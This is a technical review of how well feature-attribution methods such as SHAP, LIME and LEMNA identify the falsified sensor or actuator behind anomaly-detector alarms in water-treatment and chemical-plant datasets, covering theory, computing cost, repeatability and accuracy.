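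Control logic causes a similar problem for sensors. The SWaT attack on level sensor LIT-301 set a false reading of 1,100 millimetres. Suppose a detector has learned that the pump runs whenever the reading is above 1,000. Changing the reading by a few millimetres leaves the prediction at "on", so LIME and LEMNA give the sensor a coefficient of zero, even though its false value is the only reason for the prediction. SHAP avoids this problem because it replaces the reading with normal ones, and the prediction changes whenever a normal reading is below 1,000.

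For a device with two states, the simplest remedy is to switch it to the other state and run the detector again. This still changes one signal on its own, so the new input may be physically impossible. Switching also doesn't solve every problem with these devices, since Fung and colleagues found attacks on valves and pumps particularly hard to attribute with any method.

### One score for each signal

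All three methods give each signal a single score, so they have no separate score for an effect that two signals have together. SHAP splits that effect between the two signals. The tank's detector squares the sum of three contributions: −3 from inflow, −2 from the level change and +2 from the extra pump. Expanding the square gives six terms, which add up to the alarm's score of 9.

| Term | Amount |
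|---|---|
| Inflow alone | 9 |
| Level change alone | 4 |
| Pumps alone | 4 |
| Inflow and level change together | 12 |
| Inflow and pumps together | −12 |
| Level change and pumps together | −8 |

SHAP gives each signal its own term and half of each term it shares. The level change therefore gets 4 + 6 − 4 = 6, but this total doesn't show which readings conflict. A positive shared term means that two readings contradict each other, and only the high inflow and the falling level share one. The pump readings are consistent with both. An operator who saw the shared terms would know to check the inflow and level sensors against each other.

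Kumar and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that multiplies several independent features, each averaging zero. Every feature then gets an equal share of the output. If three features have the values 10, 1 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets a third of it, although the largest is a hundred times the smallest. Kumar and colleagues attribute the problem to Shapley's additivity condition, which makes sense for models that add separate effects but not for models that multiply them.

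*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features cannot represent some very simple functions, even when the data has only one group of correlated features. It scores groups of features instead, as ShaTS can do with a whole treatment stage. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* scores pairs of features with factorization machines, but a plant with 51 signals has 1,275 pairs, so someone still has to reduce them to a short list.

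### What a high score implies about the detector

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some attributions reveal nothing certain about how a model reacts to small changes. Its main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the whole difference between the model's output and its background output, which is Shapley's efficiency property. A method is linear if it scores each feature as if it were alone when the model only adds up separate effects. SHAP meets both conditions. The theorem doesn't cover LIME or LEMNA, because their coefficients don't add up to the output.

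Two detectors, A and B, each monitor one sensor that reads 0 in normal operation and 1 at the alarm. A's score rises steadily from 0 to 1 between these readings. B's score rises from 0 to 2 at a reading of 0.5, then falls to 1. SHAP compares only the scores at readings 0 and 1, so it gives the sensor a value of 1 in both cases. But a slightly higher reading at the alarm would raise A's score and lower B's.

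Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if a class of models is flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are, then for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some model in the class has both. Someone who uses only the attribution to choose between two kinds of local behaviour therefore can't be sure of doing better than random guessing. The theorem requires some of the background data to lie outside the neighbourhood of the input, as it normally does for a plant alarm. It also assumes continuous inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete inputs with more than a few values, but this excludes a pump that is either on or off.

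The theorem is about the worst case, and real detectors may behave better, so the team also tested trained networks on eight standard datasets. For each example, they asked whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP was close to random guessing on both questions. LIME and plain gradients could do better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

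The theorem means that an operator should not take a high SHAP value as a sign that slightly lowering the reading would reduce the anomaly score. SHAP may still be good at finding attacked sensors, which is a different task. In the toy tank, it found the false sensor more reliably than the exact gradient did, although the gradient describes local behaviour perfectly.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. Conditional attribution comes close to following this advice, because it directly measures how much the anomaly score falls when one signal returns to a normal value.

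*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones in functions whose inputs are all yes or no, such as a rule made up of valve and pump states. A feature is relevant here if it belongs to a set of values that guarantees the output and from which nothing can be dropped. The proof shows that functions with this problem exist for any number of inputs, but not how common they are.

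### Causes and their effects downstream

Even a perfect explanation of the detector can point to the wrong device. In one SWaT attack, the attackers changed the reading of the chemical sensor AIT504 to 16, which made the reverse-osmosis stage shut down. Fung and colleagues found that the prediction error for AIT504 was too small to trigger their GRU detector. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, after the plant's response had raised the total error. An accurate explanation of that alarm would identify the devices that responded rather than AIT504.

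Conditional attribution performed poorly on the same attack, number 19 in the original list. The VAE version ranked AIT504 outside the top five, with only 1% of the total attribution. In the next attack, on the same sensor, AIT504 received 92.5%.

The choice of detector may matter. Fung and colleagues suggest that a detector that predicts each signal only from its own past is especially likely to flag devices that are only responding to other signals, because it cannot relate a pump's start to the reading that caused it.

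Another option, proposed by Frye and colleagues and discussed by Kumar and colleagues, is to average only over the orders in which causes are added before their effects. In the tank, the false inflow reading makes the controller start a pump, and the pump lowers the level, so only one order remains. Inflow then gets 9, the pumps −8 and the level change 8. These shares stay the same if the controller starts two extra pumps, so inflow still ranks first in the case where ordinary SHAP put the accurate level sensor first.

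This requires someone to know the causal order, and many plants have no single one. For example, a level sensor can control a pump that changes the level. Kumar and colleagues consider the method's sensitivity to such prior knowledge a significant limitation.

Evangelatos, Diou and colleagues (2026), in *From Graphs to Gradients*, avoid the need for a causal order by modelling the plant instead of explaining a detector. They connect related signals in a graph without directions and define an energy for each state of the plant:

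*E*(*x*) = Σ φᵢⱼ(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*) + Σ φᵢ(*xᵢ*)

The first sum covers connected pairs and the second covers single signals. Normal states have low energy, and the probability of a state is proportional to exp(−β*E*(*x*)), where β sets how sharply probability falls as energy rises. A signal's local score is the absolute slope of the energy with respect to that signal or, for a device with two states, the difference in energy between them. A second score, free energy, measures how unlikely the signal's current value is when all the other signals are free to vary.

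The pair terms let the model represent signals that depend on each other, but they do not identify the cause. The tank's score has the same form as this energy, with only single terms and pair terms. At the alarm, its slope has magnitude 6 for both inflow and level change, and switching off the second pump changes the energy by 16. The local score therefore ranks the pumps first, although they are following the controller's commands.

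The SWaT example does not show whether the method does better in a real plant. In it, an attacker fixes the level sensor of the first tank at a low value, so the controller keeps the inflow pump running and the outlet valve closed until the tank overflows. Evangelatos and colleagues report that their explanation matches this chain of events, but they give no scores for the sensor, the pump or the valve. They also state that the direction of cause and effect comes from knowledge of the control logic and the timing of the attack, not from the graph.

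They measure accuracy on SWaT, but only against GNNExplainer, a method for explaining graph neural networks. As they included more of the plant's signals, the share of cases in which the top-ranked signal was correct rose from low to 100%, while GNNExplainer stayed near zero. They describe the correct answers in one place as the signals the attack affected, and in another as the injected cause. If the answers include devices that only responded to the attack, a method could get a perfect score without finding the sensor the attacker falsified.

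## What does an explanation cost to compute, and how repeatable is it?

Explaining one alarm can take millions of detector runs. The number of runs largely determines how long an operator waits for a ranking. It also affects whether repeating the explanation gives the same ranking, because LIME, SHAP and LEMNA normally choose their altered inputs at random.

### Detector runs for one alarm

An exact Shapley calculation scores every coalition of signals, so each extra signal doubles the work. With 51 signals and 500 background records, it takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ model runs, which would take more than 35,000 years at a million runs a second. Grouping the signals by SWaT's six treatment stages leaves only 64 coalitions, which take 32,000 runs.

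Kernel SHAP avoids most of this work by sampling. Franco de la Peña and colleagues give the formula behind the SHAP library's automatic setting:

coalitions = 2 × time steps × features + 2,048

By default, Kernel SHAP in the SHAP library samples 2,048 coalitions plus two for each input, and it runs the detector on each coalition once for every background record. One study's detector read 10 time steps of 69 features, so it needs 3,428 coalitions, or about 1.7 million runs with 500 background records. With the same number of background records, a window of 50 steps and 51 signals needs 7,148 coalitions and about 3.6 million runs.

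LIME and LEMNA use no background records, so each altered copy requires only one model run. The LIME library makes 5,000 copies by default, while Warnecke and colleagues used 500 for both methods. The table compares the computation needed to explain one SWaT alarm with a 50-second window.

| Method | Altered inputs | Detector runs |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, one player per reading | 7,148 | 3,574,000 |
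| Kernel SHAP, one player per signal | 2,150 | 1,075,000 |
| LIME, library default | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| LEMNA, 500 copies | 500 | 500 |
| Conditional attribution, 3 normal windows per signal | 153 | 153 |
| Raw-error ranking | 0 | 0 |

Most of Kernel SHAP's computation comes from the background data. Using 10 background records instead of 500 would cut the 3.6 million runs to about 71,000, but it would also change what SHAP compares the alarm with.

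Conditional attribution, Mishra and colleagues' method, needs few runs because it replaces one signal at a time, but it also has to search the normal records for similar windows. SWaT has about 497,000 seconds of normal data, so if a window starts at each second, one search through the full windows covers about 1.3 billion numbers. Compressing each window to eight numbers reduces this to 4 million. The method can also score each reading separately to find when an attack began, which would raise the number of runs from 153 to 7,650.

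### The cost of fitting

After the runs, each method fits its surrogate. For LIME this is a single regression on a table of 5,000 rows and 2,550 columns. The number of multiplications grows with the number of rows times the square of the number of columns. Here it is about 33 billion, which a modern processor can do in seconds.

LEMNA needs the fewest runs of the three but has the slowest fit. Expectation maximisation refits every component in every round, and the fused-lasso constraint means each refit requires solving an optimisation problem instead of applying a simple formula. With three components, as in Warnecke and colleagues' version, ten rounds take 30 constrained fits. LEMNA took about an hour to explain their largest Android app, which had 530,000 features. If the time were proportional to the number of features, a SWaT window of 2,550 numbers would take about 17 seconds.

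Comparisons from other fields in which SHAP is faster than LIME do not apply to Kernel SHAP on a plant alarm. In *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics* (2020), which tested predictions about business processes, SHAP took less than a second per explanation, while LIME slowed down as the inputs got longer. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also describes LIME as more computationally demanding, but compares it with versions of SHAP designed for particular kinds of model. One of these, TreeSHAP, computes exact values efficiently for decision trees but can't explain a recurrent or convolutional detector.

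### Measured times on SWaT

Franco de la Peña and colleagues timed Kernel SHAP and ShaTS on a workstation with an Intel i7-14700K processor and an NVIDIA RTX 4080 graphics card with 16 GB of memory. ShaTS treats all the readings of one device as a single player. Because SWaT records one reading a second, they considered a method too slow for real-time use if it took more than a second per window.

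The comparison of ShaTS with Kernel SHAP covered 30 settings, combining 500 to 8,000 coalitions with 10 to 320 background records. ShaTS always fitted in the graphics card's memory and took less than a second in most settings. Kernel SHAP often needed more than 16 GB and had to move the work to main memory, and it took more than a second in more settings than ShaTS did. With 8,000 coalitions and 320 records, it ran out of main memory too.

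That setting produces 2.56 million altered windows of 690 numbers each. At eight bytes per number, the inputs alone take up about 14 GB of memory. With a 50-second window of 51 signals, the automatic setting and 500 background records, they would take up about 73 GB. Processing the windows in batches can avoid this memory use, but it does not reduce the number of runs.

Kernel SHAP runs the detector once for each combination of coalition and background record, so doubling the number of either doubles the runs. Franco de la Peña and colleagues attribute its slowness to the exponential growth of Shapley computations, but that growth applies to exact Shapley values. Part of the speed gap probably comes from the software, since Kernel SHAP used the graphics card only to run the detector and did its own calculations on the main processor.

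ShaTS and Kernel SHAP also count coalitions differently. In the accuracy tests, ShaTS used up to 880 coalitions for each of 44 devices, or up to 38,720 in all. It scores each coalition with and without the device, so with 500 background records it needs up to about 39 million detector runs, compared with 1.7 million for Kernel SHAP. It is unclear from the description of the timing tests whether 8,000 coalitions is the number per device or the total. If it is the total, even the largest timing test used only about a fifth as many coalitions as the accuracy tests, so the fast times do not apply to the accuracy results. If it is the number per device, ShaTS ran the detector up to 88 times as often as Kernel SHAP at the same nominal setting and still finished sooner, so the difference in speed would be mainly due to the software.

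Another test lengthened the window from 2 to 60 seconds while keeping 2,000 coalitions and 40 background records. The time for ShaTS stayed nearly constant because it always computes 44 values. Kernel SHAP soon took more than one second. At 30 seconds it had 2,070 values to estimate from only 2,000 coalitions, so from that length upwards its regression had no unique solution without an extra penalty. The automatic setting would have used 10,328 coalitions at 60 seconds, so the test understates the time Kernel SHAP would take at that setting.

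Fung and colleagues give a rougher figure with the code for their comparison. Their sample experiment explains one SWaT attack at 150 time steps for each of two timings, and takes 20 minutes to two hours depending on the machine. SHAP and LEMNA each produce 300 explanations. If computing these takes up nearly all of the running time, each explanation takes 2 to 12 seconds on average. Repeating the experiment for all 32 attacks would take 11 to 64 hours for a single detector.

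### Do all the methods run in linear time?

*Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* states that LIME, SHAP, LEMNA and its own factorization machine all run in linear time, so computing time grows in proportion to the number of inputs. It reports no run times. For the factorization machine, it gives a more specific complexity of O(*kn*), where *n* is the number of inputs and *k* is the length of the list of numbers that describes each input's interactions (10 here).

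That claim is correct for one evaluation of the formula. A model with a term for every pair of 2,550 readings has about 3.2 million pair terms, but they can be added up without visiting each pair:

Σ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩xᵢxⱼ = ½ Σ_f [ (Σᵢ vᵢ_f xᵢ)² − Σᵢ vᵢ_f² xᵢ² ]

The left side runs over all pairs. The right side runs over the 2,550 inputs twice for each of the 10 entries *f* of each list, so it has about 51,000 terms.

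However, the statement about linear time is true of the surrogates' formulas but not of the whole procedure, which also includes running the detector on every altered copy and fitting the surrogate. The computation for these steps does not always grow in proportion to the inputs. If the SWaT window grows from 50 to 100 seconds, Kernel SHAP's automatic setting rises from 7,148 coalitions to 12,248, and each altered window is twice as long. The detector then processes about 3.4 times as many numbers, and an ordinary least-squares fit needs almost seven times as much arithmetic. The computation for exact Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

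### Cost per alarm and cost per second

The one-second limit makes sense only if someone wants an explanation for every window. An alarm system needs one only when the detector raises an alarm, and in the water-treatment work described in Communications of the ACM, the explanation methods ran only then.

A detector in normal operation would exceed Fung and colleagues' threshold for about 43 seconds a day. At 12 seconds per explanation, explaining those 43 one-second windows would take about nine minutes, while explaining all 86,400 of a day's windows would take 12 days.

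Alarms can continue throughout an attack, and SWaT's longest attack lasted 9.5 hours. A system that tried to explain every second of it would fall steadily further behind, so it has to choose which windows to explain. The factorization-machine paper averages the attributions from 50 consecutive time steps after each alarm, which multiplies the computing time by 50. This takes less than two minutes at 2 seconds per explanation, but at 12 seconds it takes ten minutes unless several explanations run at once, and the attack on level sensor LIT-301 lasted only seven minutes.

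### Why two runs can give different rankings

Random sampling can change a ranking, as it does for the toy tank. The tank's exact Shapley values, averaged over the six orders in which the signals can join, are 9 for inflow, 6 for level change and −6 for the pumps. The false inflow sensor gets the highest value in four of the six orders, and the accurate level sensor does in the other two. A program that saved time by trying one random order would therefore name the wrong sensor in a third of its runs. With ten random orders it would name the right one about 83% of the time, and with 100 orders more than 99% of the time.

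LIME's random error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. In the tank example, with noise of standard deviation 1 around the alarm and no distance weights, the inflow coefficient of +6 varies by about 0.5 from run to run with 500 samples and by about 0.15 with 5,000.

A real window has many more coefficients to estimate. With 500 copies and 2,550 readings, many sets of coefficients fit the copies equally well, so the result depends on the random copies and the penalty. Kernel SHAP's automatic setting always provides more coalitions than values to estimate, but the ratio falls as the window grows, from 5 coalitions per value for a window of 690 inputs to 2.8 for SWaT's 2,550 and 2.3 for WADI's 6,150. With one player per signal, SWaT would have 42 coalitions per value.

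Experiments outside industrial plants show the same pattern. *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics* found that LIME became less stable as its inputs got longer, whereas SHAP was almost perfectly stable. A version of SHAP without random sampling would produce such stability, so this result is weak evidence of how stable Kernel SHAP is on a neural network. In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021), SHAP values for one image of a handwritten digit differed by about 1% on average over 100 runs.

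A difference of 1% matters only when signals have nearly equal scores. In the ShaTS tests, Kernel SHAP's top three scores for the attack on AIT504 were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, so a 1% change in any of them could alter the order. However, each score was an average over many windows, which reduces random error.

LEMNA's explanations can vary much more between runs. Warnecke and colleagues ran it twice on the same PDF file, and some of the most relevant features in one run had very little relevance in the other. LIME's repeatability on malicious PDFs was also low.

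Sampling can also fail completely. For one harmless Android app, SHAP gave every feature a score of zero because none of its random changes altered the classifier's output. This is less likely with an anomaly score, which can change by small amounts. It could still happen when SHAP is explaining a pump's predicted state and the prediction stays "on" for every altered input.

### Faster estimates of Shapley values

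SHAP needs no sampling for some models. If a prediction is linear and absent signals are filled in independently, a signal's SHAP value is its coefficient times its difference from the background average. This formula gives inflow 3 and the pumps −2 for the tank's predicted level change. Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni (2022), in *Feature Importance for Time Series Data*, derive similar formulas for several time-series models, including VARMAX, a linear model that forecasts several signals together. The CNN, GRU and LSTM detectors are not linear, so their SHAP values still have to be estimated.

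For the tank's squared score, pairing each order with its reverse makes sampling far more efficient, because any one pair gives the exact Shapley values. If inflow joins first, then level change, then the pumps, their contributions are 9, 16 and −16. In the reverse order, the same signals contribute 9, −4 and 4, so the averages are 9, 6 and −6. In any one order, the later of two signals is credited with their whole joint effect. Reversing the order credits it to the other signal, so the average splits it equally, as the Shapley value does. A single pair is enough whenever a score contains only effects of one or two signals, as the squared error of a linear prediction does. A neural network can also have effects that depend on three or more signals, so it usually needs more than one pair.

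ShaTS divides its samples among coalition sizes in proportion to (*j* + 1)^(2/3), where *j* is the number of other groups present, but never samples more coalitions of a size than exist. With SWaT's six stages, its 120 samples cover all 32 possible coalitions of the other stages, so the stage scores are exact for the chosen background data and would be the same in every run. With 44 devices, 880 samples cover only a tiny share of the possible coalitions, so the scores can vary between runs.

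*shapr* estimates the uncertainty of its Shapley values while sampling and can stop early. With five or fewer features or groups, it scores all the coalitions (at most 32) by default, because that is usually faster. Early stopping suits plant alarms because one clearly dominant signal needs fewer samples than three signals with nearly equal scores.

Another approach is to shorten the window. TimeSHAP, according to its Python Package Index page, extends Kernel SHAP to sequences and searches for the run of recent time steps that contributed most to the output. If only the last 10 of SWaT's 50 seconds mattered, the readings to score would drop from 2,550 to 510, and the automatic setting would need 3,068 coalitions instead of 7,148. This would work less well when the oldest readings in the window matter most, as they did in the ShaTS tests when an attack was ending.

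### Repeatability on plant data

None of the three plant studies that compared these methods most directly (Fung and colleagues, Franco de la Peña and colleagues, and the factorization-machine paper) reports how much a ranking changes when someone explains the same alarm twice. The closest result comes from the study of energy consumption data, where matching the background data to each anomaly made the explanations vary less.

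Random sampling is only one source of variation. Training the detector is also random, and Fung and colleagues warn users of their code that results may differ for this reason. Explanations of two detectors trained on the same records can therefore differ, even if the explanation method uses no random numbers. SHAP scores also change when the background records are randomly selected again.

Conditional attribution uses no random sampling once the detector and the model that compresses the windows are trained, so repeating the calculation gives the same result. Retraining either model could change that result.

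A plant could test repeatability with little effort by explaining one recorded alarm ten times and counting how many of the top five signals stay the same. Each run needs a different random seed, the number that starts the random number generator, because with a fixed seed all ten rankings would match even if another seed would have put a different signal first.

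## How often do the methods find the sensor or actuator that was attacked?

A method can give the same ranking on every run and still put the wrong device first. To check whether rankings are correct, researchers need attacks whose targets they know, and the earliest checks used very few. Fung and colleagues found only two earlier studies that compared rankings with the manipulated devices and reported numerical results.

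Kravchik and Shabtai ranked the raw errors of a CNN trained on SWaT. In eight of ten attacks, the few signals with the largest errors included the manipulated device. Hwang and Lee tested an LSTM detector on a different dataset and used SHAP to explain its alarms. In the two attacks they examined, the three signals with the largest errors were enough to identify the manipulated one.

These results are weak evidence about other attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai's shortlist held between one and four signals, depending on the attack. Luck also matters in a sample of ten. Fung and colleagues later found that a CNN's five largest errors included the manipulated signal 57% of the time. A method with that success rate would get at least eight out of ten right in about one such sample in eight.

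### 156 manipulations and five detectors

Fung and colleagues collected 156 manipulations from the three test beds.

| Test bed | Sensors | Actuators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 24 | 19 | 43 |
| WADI | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Tennessee Eastman | 56 | 33 | 89 |

The simulated chemical plant supplies 57% of them, so it affects an average over all 156 more than both water plants together.

The team ran five detectors on the manipulations. Three were neural networks (CNN, GRU and LSTM), each with two layers of 64 units and a 50-step input window. The other two were statistical methods that treat each signal separately. An autoregressive model (AR) predicts a signal from its own last ten values with a linear formula. PASAD learns a compact description of a signal's normal behavior and measures how far the latest 5,000 readings have departed from it. The square of this departure replaces the prediction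 error for each signal.

Few manipulations crossed the 99.95th-percentile threshold with AR and PASAD, so the team lowered it to the 99.5th percentile for those two. One normal reading in 200 then exceeds the threshold, or about seven minutes' worth a day at one reading a second. A manipulation counts as detected if any reading during it crosses the threshold, so some of these detections are probably false alarms that occurred during an attack. If crossings were independent, the chance of at least one in 200 seconds of normal operation would be 63%, but they tend to come in runs, which lowers the figure. There is no reason to expect a ranking computed at a false alarm to place the manipulated signal near the top.

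Besides LIME, SHAP, LEMNA and four gradient-based methods, the team tried two simple counterfactual methods. The first puts a signal's readings from the alarm into an average normal window and records how much the error rises. The second puts the signal's normal average into the alarm window and records how much the error falls. In SHAP's terms, they measure a signal's effect when it joins the coalition first and last, respectively. In the toy tank, both rank the false inflow sensor first, but the second scores it only 9, compared with 8 for the accurate level sensor.

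### A controlled test with one altered signal

Fung and colleagues built a case in which only one signal could have caused the error, and used it to choose which methods to test on real attacks.

1. Take a window of normal data, run the detector on it and store the prediction.
2. Treat the stored prediction as what the plant did next, so that the error is exactly zero.
3. Shift one signal in the window by two standard deviations and run the detector again.
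4. Compare the new prediction with the stored one. The shift has caused all of the error.
5. Rank the signals and note the position of the shifted one.

They repeated this for every signal, with each of the three neural networks on each of the three plants. On the CNN trained on SWaT, the average rank of the shifted signal was 2.6 for SHAP, 3.8 for LEMNA and 16.4 for raw errors. LEMNA and saliency maps did better than raw errors in all nine combinations of network and plant. SHAP did better than raw errors on both water plants but not on the simulated chemical plant.

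LIME did worse than SHAP and LEMNA, so the team dropped it. They suggest that a linear formula cannot capture how a plant's signals depend on each other. That is unlikely to be the whole reason, because Kernel SHAP fits a linear formula too. The LIME library's default quartile bins and ten-feature limit could also explain the result, if the team kept them.

The test puts raw errors at a disadvantage. When an attacker falsifies a reading, it usually differs from the detector's prediction, so the manipulated signal has an error. Here the stored values contain no false reading, so the shifted signal has an error only if the shift changes the network's prediction for that signal. The test also leaves out the plant's response. It shows that SHAP and LEMNA can trace a disturbed prediction back to the input that disturbed it, which is only part of the problem in a real attack.

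### How well raw errors do when the alarm sounds

For real attacks and simulated manipulations, Fung and colleagues ranked the signals by their raw error at the first time step when the anomaly score crossed the threshold.

| Detector | Detected, of 156 | Ranked first | In top 5 | In top 10 | AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
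| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |

(The running text of the paper gives 93 detections for PASAD and 83 for the GRU, but the counts for the separate plants add up to the figures above.)

The percentages exclude manipulations that the detector missed, for which an operator gets no ranking. Across all 156 manipulations, the right signal ranked first in 26% (40) with the CNN, 17% with the GRU and the LSTM, 15% with PASAD and 6% with AR.

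The GRU has the best AvgRank but detected the fewest manipulations, including only 20 of the 43 in SWaT. If the ones it missed were the hardest to locate, leaving them out improves its AvgRank. AR and PASAD detected the most manipulations and had the worst AvgRank, probably because they model each signal alone.

No method could reach 100% in the "ranked first" column, because only one signal per attack can come first and the 67 manipulations in the two water plants belong to 47 attacks. With the 89 simulated manipulations included, the highest possible figure is 136 out of 156, or 87%. Even allowing for that limit, 39% is far lower than eight successes in ten attacks had suggested.

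### SHAP and LEMNA against raw errors

Fung and colleagues then computed SHAP and LEMNA attributions for the same alarms, using the 50 time steps before each detection as input. This is detection-time attribution, the only kind an operator can get during an attack. The table gives the AvgRank for each method.

| Detector | Raw errors | SHAP | LEMNA | Saliency maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.187 | 0.224 | 0.246 | 0.257 |
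| GRU | 0.141 | 0.193 | 0.242 | 0.221 |
| LSTM | 0.171 | 0.214 | 0.236 | 0.248 |

Raw errors performed best with all three networks, although they had performed worse almost everywhere in the controlled test. In a plant with 51 signals, an operator working down SHAP's list would check two or three more devices on average than one working down the list of raw errors. An operator using LEMNA's list would check three to five more.

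The team published sample output from their code for one SWaT attack. When the attack was detected, the manipulated signal ranked 3rd by raw error, 9th by LEMNA and 15th by SHAP.

The differences between the averages are fairly small, and Fung and colleagues describe the attribution methods as having "similar or worse accuracy". They give top-k accuracy only for raw errors, so SHAP could rank the right signal first more often and still have a worse average, if it ranked the signal far down the list when it missed. Their figures also pool the three plants, which hides any difference between the water plants and the simulator.

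The result applies when SHAP and LEMNA are used to explain only the prediction with the largest error. ShaTS did better than ordinary Kernel SHAP on a different detector. The result also depends on timing, since SHAP and LEMNA do better than raw errors when the window begins at the start of the attack.

### All three methods on the same alarms

*Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) supplies what the main comparison by Fung and colleagues leaves out, which is a score for LIME on real attacks. Its main purpose was to test a new surrogate, a factorization machine (FM), against LIME, SHAP and LEMNA. As with LIME, the researchers fit it to noisy copies of the alarm's input, weighted by closeness. (The noise has a variance of 0.05.) The later steps differ:

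1. Fit a formula with a weight for each signal and a weight for each pair of signals. A penalty pushes weak weights towards zero.
2. For each signal, add up its pair weights, rescale the sum and mix it with the signal's own weight.
3. Rank the signals by the mixed score.

Step 2 is needed to compare the FM with the other methods, but it turns the pairs back into one score per signal. The researchers tried two mixtures of the signal's own weight and its pairs, 50/50 and 30/70, and got almost the same results.

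The toy tank shows that pair weights do not necessarily identify the attacked device. Expanding its score, (*d* − *q* + 2*p*)², gives a weight of −2 for level change and inflow, +4 for level change and pumps, and −4 for inflow and pumps. These weights come from the detector's formula, so they are the same at every alarm, whichever device the attacker manipulates. In a neural network the weights can vary from one alarm to the next, so they may be more informative there.

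The researchers trained a CNN and an LSTM and used only the LSTM for the comparison, because the two detected similar numbers of attacks. They averaged each method's attributions over the 50 time steps after detection. These are the results on SWaT, with the equal mixture for the FM:

| Method | AvgRank, all attacks | Top-1 | Top-5 | AvgRank, multi-signal attacks | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
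| SHAP | 0.291 | 6.3% | 21.3% | 0.189 | 10% | 35% |
| LEMNA | 0.302 | 6.2% | 20.4% | 0.201 | 10% | 30% |
| FM | 0.341 | 6.8% | 18.4% | 0.154 | 25% | 35% |
| LIME | 0.359 | 0% | 10.2% | 0.171 | 0% | 25% |

All four methods did poorly over the full set of attacks. A random order of the 51 signals would put the manipulated one in the top five about 10% of the time, and LIME did no better. SHAP and LEMNA put it there about 20% of the time.

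The FM did better only on attacks that manipulated several signals at once. On these attacks, its AvgRank was 19% lower than SHAP's and 23% lower than LEMNA's, which fits the researchers' claim of an improvement of about 20%. But the LSTM had detected only eight of SWaT's 13 multi-signal attacks. The top-1 and top-5 figures for these attacks are all multiples of 5%, which would fit a total of 20 manipulated signals. If so, the rise in top-1 accuracy from 10% to 25% is a difference of three signals.

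The researchers say LIME performed poorly on multi-signal attacks too. It never ranked a manipulated signal first, but its AvgRank was better than SHAP's or LEMNA's. That could happen if LIME usually placed the manipulated signals fairly high while the other two placed some at the top and others far down.

The FM's AvgRank was 0.05 worse than SHAP's over all SWaT attacks. It was better than SHAP's on the multi-signal attacks, so it must have been more than 0.05 worse on the single-signal ones. This weakens the researchers' conclusion, based on results from the other plant, WADI, that the method also does well when an attacker manipulates one signal.

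The WADI results cover only single-signal attacks because the researchers left out the one multi-signal attack that the LSTM detected. The FM figures here are for the 30/70 mixture.

| Method | AvgRank | Top-1 | Top-5 | Top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEMNA | 0.117 | 69.5% | 72.0% | 72.5% |
| FM | 0.122 | 56.1% | 74.6% | 75.0% |
| SHAP | 0.154 | 70.7% | 71.8% | 75.0% |
| LIME | 0.366 | 0% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

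SHAP and LEMNA ranked the attacked device first about 70% of the time, far more often than on SWaT. When they missed, however, they often ranked it much lower. SHAP had an AvgRank of 0.154 with 70.7% of cases in first place, so the device's average position in the other cases was about 0.5, the same as in a random order. The average position in misses was about 0.37 for LEMNA and 0.27 for the FM. An operator using SHAP in this plant would usually find the device at the top of the list, but could not rely on the rest of the list when it was not there.

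LIME ranked last by AvgRank on both plants, which agrees with Fung and colleagues' controlled test. SHAP did better than LEMNA at detection time with all three of Fung and colleagues' networks and on SWaT here, but LEMNA did better on WADI.

The study does not compare the four explanation methods with raw-error ranking, which takes almost no extra computation, so it cannot show whether any of them does better. The researchers also probably counted manipulations as attacks. The study lists 24 attacks in WADI, but that dataset has 15 attacks with 24 manipulations, and the study's detection counts for both plants exactly match Fung and colleagues' counts of detected manipulations.

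They also discuss one attack in detail, number 27, in which the attackers manipulated the chemical sensors AIT402 and AIT502. The FM gave this pair a strong weight, but its linear part had already given both sensors individual weights among the three largest. The third belonged to the flow sensor FIT201, which the attackers had not touched.

### Studies that explain attacks but do not count successes

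*Unveiling anomalies in industrial control systems* (Oswal, Shinde and Murli, 2025) applied Kernel SHAP to an autoencoder that reads 12 seconds of SWaT data, or 612 readings. The autoencoder detected 31 of the 41 attacks. Explanations of the autoencoder's error take the observed values into account, unlike the explanations that Fung and colleagues tested.

In one attack, the attackers set the reading of the chemical sensor AIT-202 to 6 when the true value was above 7.05, which caused the pump P-203 to shut down. The average SHAP value was 0.0096 for AIT-202, about 14 times the 0.0007 for P-203. In the other attack, the three highest-ranked signals were AIT-502, P-501 and UV-401, the three that the attackers had manipulated.

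Both explanations are correct, but they cover only two of the 31 detected attacks, and Oswal and colleagues report no success rate for the others. They chose which windows to explain by matching alarms with the recorded attack periods, which an operator could not do during an attack. One SHAP explanation took about 40 seconds on their graphics processor, so explaining one window from each of the 31 attacks would have taken about 21 minutes. Comparing the top-ranked signal in each explanation with the attack list would then have given a success rate to compare with the figures of Fung and colleagues.

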